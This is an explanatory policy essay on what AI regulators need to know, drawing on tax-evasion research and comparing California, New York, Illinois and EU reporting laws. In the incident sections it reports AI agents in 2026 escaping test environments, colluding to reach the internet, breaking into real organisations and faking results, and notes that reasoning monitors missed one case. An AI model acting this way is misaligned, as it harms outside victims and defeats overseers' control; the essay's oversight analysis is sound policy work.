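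Most of the firms did nothing, and only 11 to 19 per cent, depending on the round, filed an amended return. Some never saw the email, and about 7 per cent of the messages bounced. The rest had little to fear, because the authority could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered it by hand, which was expensive. The authority had caught all of these firms but was unlikely to make any given one pay, so p in the evasion condition has to be the chance of being caught and made to pay.

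In the first round, the notices did not state the authority's own figure for revenue. Firms that raised their declared revenue added only 36 cents for each dollar of the shortfall, and 6 per cent of those that amended matched the authority's figure exactly. In later rounds the notices stated the figure, and firms added about 93 cents per dollar. More than a third of those that amended declared exactly the stated figure. Firms seem to have worked out how much the authority knew and admitted that much.

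Firms that reported more revenue also reported more costs, by 96 cents for every added dollar of revenue. In an offsetting adjustment like this, a firm changes a figure that isn't checked to cancel the effect of one that has become checkable. Suppose profit is taxed at an illustrative 25 per cent. A firm that reports another 1,000 dollars of revenue and no new costs owes another 250 dollars. If it also reports another 960 dollars of costs, its profit rises by 40 dollars and it owes another 10. Firms most often listed the extra costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify.

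Carrillo and colleagues think it unlikely that firms were simply correcting honest mistakes, such as forgetting a whole branch of the business along with its costs. The profit rate on the added business was unrelated to the rate on the original return, and firms matched costs to revenue closely even when the sums ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Also, 28 per cent of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue, and a firm is unlikely to forget that it was trading. An empty return does not look suspicious in Ecuador, since a registered firm must file one even in a year when it does no business, but more than half of the notices concerned gaps of over 50,000 dollars.

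Some of the added costs may have been real. About a quarter of all returns declared lower costs than third parties had reported. Carrillo and colleagues attribute this to how the tax authority picks firms to audit. A profit of $100 looks plausible on sales of $1,000 but suspicious on sales of $1 million, so a firm that wants to declare a small profit does better to understate both its sales and its costs. When the notices led such a firm to raise its sales figure, it could add back costs it had left out, and perhaps invent others. Only a full audit could distinguish the real costs from the invented ones. The notices brought in about $2 million. If the firms that amended their returns had matched the authority's revenue figure and changed nothing else, they would have owed around $23 million more.

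### What makes a report hard to evade

Third-party reports worked far better in Denmark than in Ecuador. A report is hard to evade when its source shares no interest with the party it describes and the authority also checks the other figures that determine what that party owes. Ecuador's experience shows that the authority must also be able to act when a report doesn't match what the party declared, a condition that is easy to overlook in a country with working courts.

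The near-certain detection in the Danish model depends on the employer and the worker not colluding. Two people who trust each other can agree to leave a cash payment off the books, but a company with hundreds of employees and proper accounts would find that hard to keep secret. The audit results are consistent with this, since people in firms with fewer than ten employees were more likely to need a correction, even after the researchers accounted for the amount of self-reported income.

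Reports are even harder to evade when the parties to a transaction have opposed interests. A buyer in Ecuador wants to declare a purchase in full because it reduces the buyer's tax, while the seller wants the sale to go unreported. Customs analysts rely on something similar when they compare one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports. The buyer has less reason to report in full, though, if it also wants to look small, as many Ecuadorian firms apparently did. A cloud provider that reported on an AI developer would be something of an outsider, but it would also earn money from that developer.

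Checking the other figures is expensive, and an authority that can't afford it can change the rule so that less depends on those figures. Carrillo and colleagues suggest allowing firms to deduct only costs that are easy to verify. Other economists have argued that a poor country may do better to tax sales rather than profits, even though such a tax distorts production. Under a tax on sales, a firm with high sales and thin margins may owe more than it can reasonably pay. AI regulators face a similar choice when they attach duties to a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the law covers a model or its developer. Compute is easier to check than danger, but a rule that counts only training compute gives developers a reason to get more of a model's ability from work the rule doesn't count.

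Each of the six types has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Type of evasion | Example from history or tax | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moving away | Settling in hills beyond a king's reach | Training or incorporating in another country |
| Hiding | Leaving cassava in the ground | Running a model on private hardware |
| Splitting below a threshold | Keeping a French firm at 49 employees | Dividing training among entities or runs |
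| Relabelling | Replacing employees with agency workers | Calling a new model an update |
| Shifting to an unchecked figure | Raising "Other Administrative Costs" | Moving work from training to inference |
| Filing false or empty reports | Declaring no revenue in a year of trading | Leaving models or incidents out of a report |

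## What does a regulator of AI need to see?

A tax office needs to know what people earn because its job is to tax their income. AI regulators can have several jobs. A government may ask them to work out which companies a law covers, judge a model's danger before many people use it, trace a harm to its source, or check that companies are keeping a promise, such as one to slow down. Each job requires different information, and some require much less than others.

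To know which developers a law covers, an authority needs each developer's legal name, a responsible contact, and the fact that determines coverage, such as revenue or training compute. It does not need to know how the models behave. Officials cannot tell from this list alone whether a developer has failed to register, so they need to compare it with another source, such as a list of cloud providers' largest customers.

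Developers usually release a model with filters that block dangerous requests, and the same model can do far more harm without them. A regulator therefore can't judge a model's danger from a test score without knowing which version the testers used and which safeguards they had switched off. It also needs to know who will use the model, including the developer's own staff. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain advanced AI, argues that governments need this information before developers build systems that can automate AI research, which may be well before any release. The paper concedes that benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, often miss important abilities.

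Tracing a harm to an AI model means matching the victim's record of what happened to its systems, and when, with the operator's record of what the model was doing at that time. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models, announced that an AI agent, a model that works through a task over many steps on its own, had broken into its systems. The public learned whose agent it was on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that to find the cause of an incident, investigators also need structured information such as the user's prompts, which existing reporting systems don't supply.

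Checking a slowdown is the hardest job, because the authority has to rule out work that nobody declared. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips promises to start no large training run for a month. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the chips could perform about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If the developer accounts for 90 per cent of these, about 10²⁵ remain unexplained, which is more than the 6 × 10²⁴ needed to train the 100-billion-weight model described earlier. Anthropic argued in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that any industry-wide slowdown should be "legible and verifiable". In this example, a record of 90 per cent of the operations would not be enough to verify one.

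The four jobs draw on five kinds of record.

| Object | Least information needed, and for which job | Who holds the record | How fast it goes out of date | Can anyone independent check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Legal name, contact and the fact that brings the company under the law, to know whom the law covers | The developer; company registries have the name | Within months, or at once if a training run crosses a legal limit | Partly, by comparison with the customers of cloud providers and chip sellers |
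| Compute | Chips owned or rented, and what they were used for, to check a slowdown | The developer, cloud provider and chip seller | Within weeks | Providers can confirm the quantity but often not the purpose |
| Models and their tested abilities | Version, tests, results and safeguards in force, to judge danger | The developer and any outside testers | With each new version, or when users find better ways to run an old one | Only someone with access to the model |
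| Uses | Who is running the model, for what kind of task, and what it can connect to, to judge danger and trace harm | The developer or host; for a downloaded model, perhaps only the user | Within days or hours | Business customers and testing partners can check their own part |
| Incidents | Time, model, system affected and a preserved log, to trace harm | Whoever ran the model, and the victim if it noticed | The facts don't change, but companies may delete the logs | The victim can confirm the effect but rarely the cause |

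Records of companies and chips are the easiest for outsiders to check, but they reveal the least about danger. *The Closing Window* proposes a minimum that covers several rows: mandatory reports on abilities, incidents and hardware stocks, plus legal protection for employees who reveal what the reports leave out.

### A little about everyone, or a lot about a few

A regulator with limited staff can collect a few facts about every developer or examine one company closely, but it can't do much of both. Basic facts about every developer let it notice who is missing or stands out, while disagreeing with a company requires a close look at its models and logs, which takes much longer. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate four incidents at Anthropic, the initial term was eight weeks. At that pace, a single team would complete about six such investigations a year.

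Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much access can vary even at one company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Because the reviews dealt with different risks, comparing them doesn't show how much the extra data changed the verdict. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October METR's researchers gained further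 access, much like that of staff. Anthropic consented to all of this access, and such arrangements don't help an authority understand a company that refuses them.

How much breadth and depth a regulator needs depends on the job. Knowing whom a law covers requires almost only breadth. Judging danger requires depth at the few companies with the strongest models, plus enough breadth to identify them. Tracing harm requires every operator to keep a basic log, but an investigator needs to open only the relevant one. Enforcing a slowdown requires both breadth and depth, because an unlisted data centre or a mislabelled training run inside a listed one could defeat it.

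Arnold and Llerena apply similar reasoning to incident reports. They propose that many kinds of incident trigger a short report, but only a narrower group trigger the burdensome duties. METR proposes that companies track all such incidents and that independent researchers lead or review deep investigations of the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results.

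### Should governments wait for harm?

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early case for collecting information in advance. At the time, governments learned about AI mostly by convening experts occasionally, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow. They expected new products to keep surprising officials, who would then make hurried laws, and companies to fund measurement schemes that suited themselves. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes.

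One example Whittlestone and Clark wanted to build on was a set of tests by the US standards agency, NIST. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial computer-vision systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like these continuously, because companies keep updating their products. They also suggested tracking who controls talent, data and computing power, since changes there may give earlier warning than test scores.

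Under their proposal, governments would see only what an ordinary customer could see. That makes monitoring easier for companies to accept, but it leaves out every model that a company is still testing or has kept for itself, which matters more now than it did in 2021.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that limited evidence may justify delaying substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, because process rules produce evidence. Their 15 "evidence-seeking" goals include registering frontier models that the developer never releases, outside risk assessments, records of compute, protection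 for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, before several American states passed AI laws, the European Union fully met nine of the goals and the United Kingdom met one.

Casper and colleagues argue against waiting for evidence to emerge on its own, mainly because companies shape that evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court. If the law required every developer to record dangers in writing, a company would gain less by staying ignorant of them.

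Others want the evidence first. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom Casper and colleagues quote, would not change existing rules until researchers understand what risk AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors hold that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Like Casper and colleagues, they call for a registry and incident reporting, but they don't give regulators a particular role in either.

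A harder objection is that a government starting early may collect the wrong things. The examples in the 2021 proposal were mostly facial recognition, faked video and image-labelling tests. A reporting form built around them would have had no field for an AI agent that breaks into another company. This is a better reason to let officials revise the form, as Arnold and Llerena recommend, than to have no form.

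The other objection is cost. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that the worst result of a registration rule is some unnecessary paperwork. They don't measure the burden, however. It is plausibly small when a developer only has to submit a name and an address, but an outside risk assessment can take weeks of skilled work.

A compromise is to require reports only after serious harm. Arnold and Llerena object that officials will usually have heard of a disaster before the report arrives. The disagreement is then about whether near misses help predict disasters. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Engineers had neglected safety warnings partly because its nine earlier flights had succeeded. One case can't settle the question for AI, and a duty to report every near miss could make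 the few important ones hard to find.

### Claude's break-ins during security tests

In a cybersecurity evaluation, testers give a model a practice target to measure how well it can attack computers. In four such exercises in 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. An outside partner, Irregular, had built all four exercises.

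According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and identified three within a day. The earliest of these dated from April. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. It could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. In August, while assembling transcripts (the logs of what a model did) for METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

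Governments mostly responded after the companies' announcements. Reuters (2026) reported on 23 July that President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the OpenAI case, which the company had already disclosed. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, METR's president stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about how AI systems have behaved (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

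Supporters of minimal duties can fairly point out that OpenAI's voluntary disclosure led Anthropic to search. But when disclosure is voluntary, a regulator can't tell whether a company that reports nothing has had no incidents or has chosen not to reveal them. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cautioned that companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind might have had similar incidents without revealing them. Meta disclosed one within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

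Most of the records in the table would not have helped an authority learn of the Claude incidents sooner. A register of developers would have identified Anthropic but not the incidents. Compute records would hardly have changed, because each run was one copy of a model working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. A public list of incidents would have been late, because the entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), is dated 10 August.

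The useful record was a log of connections leaving the test environment, which belongs in the "uses" row. There should have been no such connections, so even one was a warning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar incident and caught it this way. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents under test began acting against real people and organisations on 25 July. On 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so its monitoring had to distinguish odd traffic from normal traffic, whereas at Irregular any outside traffic would have been odd. AISI was somewhat lucky to catch the incident, since it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

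A connection log is also useful because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident that most worried the company, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

Reading only some of the transcripts would probably have failed as well. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Its first search covered 141,006 runs, of which six involved a break-in. If a company reviews a random 1 per cent of its runs, the chance of including at least one of those six is

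1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

and even a 10 per cent sample would miss all six more than half the time. After finding the January case, Anthropic combined breadth with depth. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

An alert in a company's log reaches an authority only if someone is required to report it. Irregular could have reported as a third party, but it had not noticed the open connection either, and a testing firm that works for a developer has a reason not to report problems. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's law does not protect such firms from retaliation if they report.

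Even a prompt report might have misled the authority about the cause. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. By September, it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, examined the models' internal activity, and concluded that the models were reckless and biased towards evidence that let them continue. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company send a brief notice first and a full report once it has dealt with the emergency, which would suit a case like this, but someone still has to be able to test the full report. They said in remarks quoted by Common Dreams that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent.

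## What do current laws reveal about developers and the models they keep in-house?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each now have a law that requires developers to report certain things. The US federal government has a voluntary arrangement for seeing new models before release.

### What developers have to file

The first of these laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times the compute of the 100-billion-weight model described earlier. A developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

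A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. When the developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The confidential summaries are due every three months, unless the developer specifies another "reasonable schedule".

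The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) adds a register. A large developer may not build, release or run a frontier model in the state without filing its business names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. It must renew the entry every two years, or sooner if the facts change, and the state publishes a list of developers that have filed. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

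The act doesn't require the register to include models, compute or data centres. But the office that runs the register can prescribe the form and adopt rules for further reports, so it could try to get a list of each company's unreleased models without a new law.

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026 and added yearly independent third-party audits, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit rules. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may forbid copying and note-taking. The state receives only a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor judges whether the company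 substantially complied with the act, not whether its models are safe, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass.

In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to comply. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the Act's compute threshold. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers of the most powerful models must also give the authorities a safety framework and a detailed report on each model they place on the market.

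The federal arrangement dates from President Trump's June 2026 executive order, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. In late July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it covered and whether it was truly voluntary. There was reason to doubt that it was voluntary, because on 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

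In the table, S marks self-reporting, T marks third-party reporting, and I marks an independent check. Employee reports count as T because the company doesn't supply them.

| Law | Who must register | What developers and others file | Deadline for incident reports | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Nobody | Framework (S), report on each released model (S), internal-use summary (S), reports from employees or the public (T) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (S) | Nobody routinely |
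| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, every two years (S) | Framework (S), report on each released model (S), internal-use summary (S), incident reports from the public (T) | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent risks (S) | No required audit, but a new state research centre will evaluate advanced models (I) |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year (S) | Framework from 2028 (S), report on each released model (S), internal-use summary (S), reports from employees (T) | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent risks (S) | A paid outside auditor, every year from 2028 (I) |
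| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Nobody, but developers must notify the Commission of models above the threshold (S) | Framework (S), detailed report on each marketed model (S), further documents on request (S) | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm (S) | The Commission's AI Office, if it chooses to evaluate a model (I) |
| US voluntary framework | Nobody | Early access to models, if the company agrees (I) | None published | Federal testers, for the models they receive (I) |

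Most of the entries are self-reported. None of these laws requires a cloud provider, chip seller or business customer to report on a developer, and the third-party entries depend on someone choosing to report. In the Danish tax audits, most of the evasion was in income that only the taxpayer reported. Frontier developers are far fewer and more closely watched than Danish taxpayers, so the audits don't show how often developers will mislead an authority. They suggest that developers are most likely to report falsely about facts that only they know, which include almost everything about a model kept in-house.

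An official in California can confirm that a framework exists, covers the ten required topics and had its yearly review, but checking whether it is true requires evidence the company doesn't have to send. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is a violation, but the penalty is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for violations after the first. New York's office can also charge $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failing to register. Bad publicity would probably cost a developer more than any of these fines.

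The revenue test leaves another gap. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model, use it only in-house and sell nothing. It would have no duty to register, publish a framework or summarise its internal use. It would have to report critical incidents, but California's and New York's civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

### Would the break-ins of 2026 have counted?

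California and New York both define a "critical safety incident" as any of the same four events. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such deception.

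Nothing published about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggests that anyone was hurt or that losses came near $1 billion, so only the category for deception could apply. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, but OpenAI's case is more open to argument. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) recounts that the agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another but found an unintended way to communicate, then worked together to reach the internet. A lawyer could agree that the agents got around the developer's controls and still doubt that this was deception. The European Code comes closer to covering an incident of this kind because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches, even by a model that is never released.

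Shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped with Anthropic's earliest case. The states' deadlines run from when the developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed until August, so even a 72-hour deadline would not have produced a report until August.

The reports that do arrive can contain very little. California's form has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether internal use was involved. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to, so an authority could be left with a mistaken first account of the cause.

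### Three gaps around internal models

Developers can give a model much more freedom in-house than in the version they offer customers. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and systems that can alter a company's code or start training runs. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test.

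Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps. They worked from legal texts, so they can show what a company could lawfully leave out but not how much companies do leave out.

The first gap in the California and New York laws is their scope. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a release report for a model it keeps in-house or lends to an outside firm for testing. The developer's framework must explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither act defines how much use is extensive. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. An official couldn't tell from either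 act when in those six months the use became extensive. Developers must also send summaries of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a developer that has not assessed a model seems to have nothing to send.

As written, the EU rules cover more. They apply to a system that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for systems built solely for scientific research. They also apply to a general-purpose model once it is "placed on the market", and one of the Act's explanatory recitals says this includes building the model into a system that goes into service. If that applies to in-house systems, developers would seem to have to submit the detailed model report for them too. Kwon and Casper nevertheless expect regulators to receive mostly the high-level framework, and describe the key boundaries as untested.

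The second gap is that assessments happen at fixed points while internal models keep changing. A company that releases a model has to keep it fairly stable for customers. In-house, staff can retrain it on company code, connect it to new tools or split it into several versions. The developer decides which changes are big enough to report, both under the European Code and in the American states. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer ignores any update that improves the model's score on a key test by less than 5 per cent. Ten updates of 3 per cent each would multiply the score by

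1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34

and the developer would have reported none of this 34 per cent gain. This is a version of splitting an activity below a threshold, though here it can happen without anyone intending it. A rule could prevent it by making developers compare each version with the last one they reported rather than with the one before.

The third gap is information. A released model generates evidence that its developer doesn't control, such as complaints from users, tests by researchers and scrutiny by competitors. There is almost no such evidence about an internal model, so an authority often can't tell that there is anything to ask about.

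### The circular problem

An authority normally first establishes that a law covers an activity, then demands the records, assesses them and enforces the law. Kwon and Casper point out that this order fails for internal models. Whether the law applies depends on facts such as how much compute the developer used and what the model does. Those facts are in the developer's records, which the authority can demand only once it has established that the law applies.

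The federal bill would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights from any covered developer, which is more than any of the state laws allows, but the department would have to know which developers to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on releasing a model without complying, so a company that never released its model could ignore it. Kwon and Casper argue that such a company could break the law undetected for years unless an employee spoke up.

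New York requires large developers to identify themselves on a register and makes it an offence not to. California has no register, so the state must work out whom its law covers. This matters less than it might, because people who follow the industry can name the leading developers. It is harder to spot companies that are not known for AI, such as a trading firm that trains a large model for its own use, and unknown models inside well-known companies. New York's register doesn't reveal those unknown models, because it lists only companies.

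The argument is slightly too strong when applied to the states, because an attorney general can usually investigate a suspected breach of state law without first proving that the law applies. But the attorney general needs some reason to suspect a breach, and outsiders have few when a developer keeps a model in-house.

A state could tie the duty to report to something easy to see, as Ecuador does by requiring every registered firm to file a tax return. It could make every company above a certain level of revenue and computing spending declare whether it has trained a frontier model. A company that hid one would then have to make a false statement, which is riskier than saying nothing. Regulators could also start with cloud providers and chip sellers.

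On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. It said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

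SB 53 had then been in force for almost eleven months, so the Office of Emergency Services may already have had about three rounds of internal-use summaries from each company. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they mention these models. If the companies keep their best models in-house, the laws will produce less information just as the models become more dangerous, because the public report, the EU's detailed report and early federal access all depend on a release.

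### What a company's own account leaves out

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report gives some idea of how much a reader can learn from a developer's account of itself. In the section METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR read the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one.

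METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

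A reader of the public version could therefore have reached the same conclusion as METR while trusting one of the reasons for it too much. That matters because the next model can lack the current model's limits. If low risk depends on those limits rather than on good monitoring, an authority has more to worry about and needs to reassess the risk each time a stronger model goes into use. METR's review also appeared about three months after the date to which the risk estimate applied.

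This is one report from one company that volunteered the material, and a less willing developer might leave out more. California's authorities ordinarily receive less than METR did, because the law requires summaries and lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, but they don't have to submit it.

### Employees, inspectors and auditors

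An employee can tell an authority about a model that the authority wouldn't know to ask about. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. They can report to the attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents this channel as an Illinois improvement on California, but SB 53 already requires it. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

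Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential because insiders may be the only reliable source, but they note that it depends on someone recognising a problem and risking their career to report it. The legal test is also demanding. An engineer who knew of a much stronger unreleased model, but not of any breach or specific danger, might not qualify. But when a company uses a model throughout its business, many employees know about it, which makes it hard to keep secret.

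On-site inspectors could see what a developer is doing without waiting for someone to volunteer the information. Kwon and Casper draw a comparison with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. METR's staff-like access at Anthropic is similar, except that Anthropic agreed to it and could presumably end it. An evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Developers object that outsiders could leak trade secrets, which are very valuable in this industry. Banking, nuclear power and medicine have systems that let officials see confidential material, but these systems need secure facilities and trained staff, and they took time to build.

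Legislators currently favour audits as the remedy. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan federal draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the same idea. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed successor to New York's law would also require audits by state-licensed firms, give regulators more power to examine model development and possibly limit the computing that companies can use. Licensed auditors could lose their licence as well as a client, which weakens the main objection to Illinois's system. Licensing can't create qualified auditors, though, and Latham & Watkins expect few at first, because financial auditors seldom know AI safety and AI safety researchers have seldom done formal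 audits.

Kwon and Casper also suggest changing what triggers the duties. A law could apply once a company relies on a model's work or lets it reach sensitive systems, whatever the company calls the activity. This trigger fits the danger well, but the authority would depend on the company to report when it had been met. A threshold for the total compute used for inference would be easier to check, but it would cover some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones. An overly broad rule could also burden ordinary research.

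### Can the agencies use what they receive?

Three state authorities may soon receive reports on the same event at different times. If a developer discovered an incident on 1 March 2027, it would have to report it to New York and Illinois by 4 March and to California by 16 March. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act allows this, because it lets New York's office pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental bodies. California's narrower provision lets its authorities forward incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention internal-use summaries.

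Sharing reports with more authorities creates more places from which secrets can leak. New York exempts the reports it shares from its own public-records law, but it can't control how another state's law would treat a copy. Still, sharing takes fewer resources than an audit, and it would let officials notice when a company had described one event differently to two authorities.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats deciding which incident reports deserve attention as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. The title describes the approach behind SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and the state checks their claims. Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a first step, and advise California to make sure the government receives enough information on serious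 incidents and to strengthen the organisations able to test models.

Anthropic's search for break-ins shows why sorting is hard, since it found only one serious incident for every 2.3 million transcripts its scan flagged. No state office could review that much material, so the company has to do most of the filtering. An authority can then either define reportable events so narrowly that it receives almost no reports, as California has done, or widen the definition and set rules for what to read first. It might start with ongoing dangers and faults that other companies may share. It could also look for reports that contradict the developer's last internal-use summary, a check that requires little technical knowledge.

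Comparing companies is harder because each developer designs its own framework and chooses its own tests, even though the California legislature called for "standardized" reporting in SB 53's opening findings. Illinois at least requires large developers to publish their release reports in machine-readable form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the American states and abroad, on publishing safety frameworks. These frameworks help hold a company to its commitments, but they are also the documents the developer controls most.

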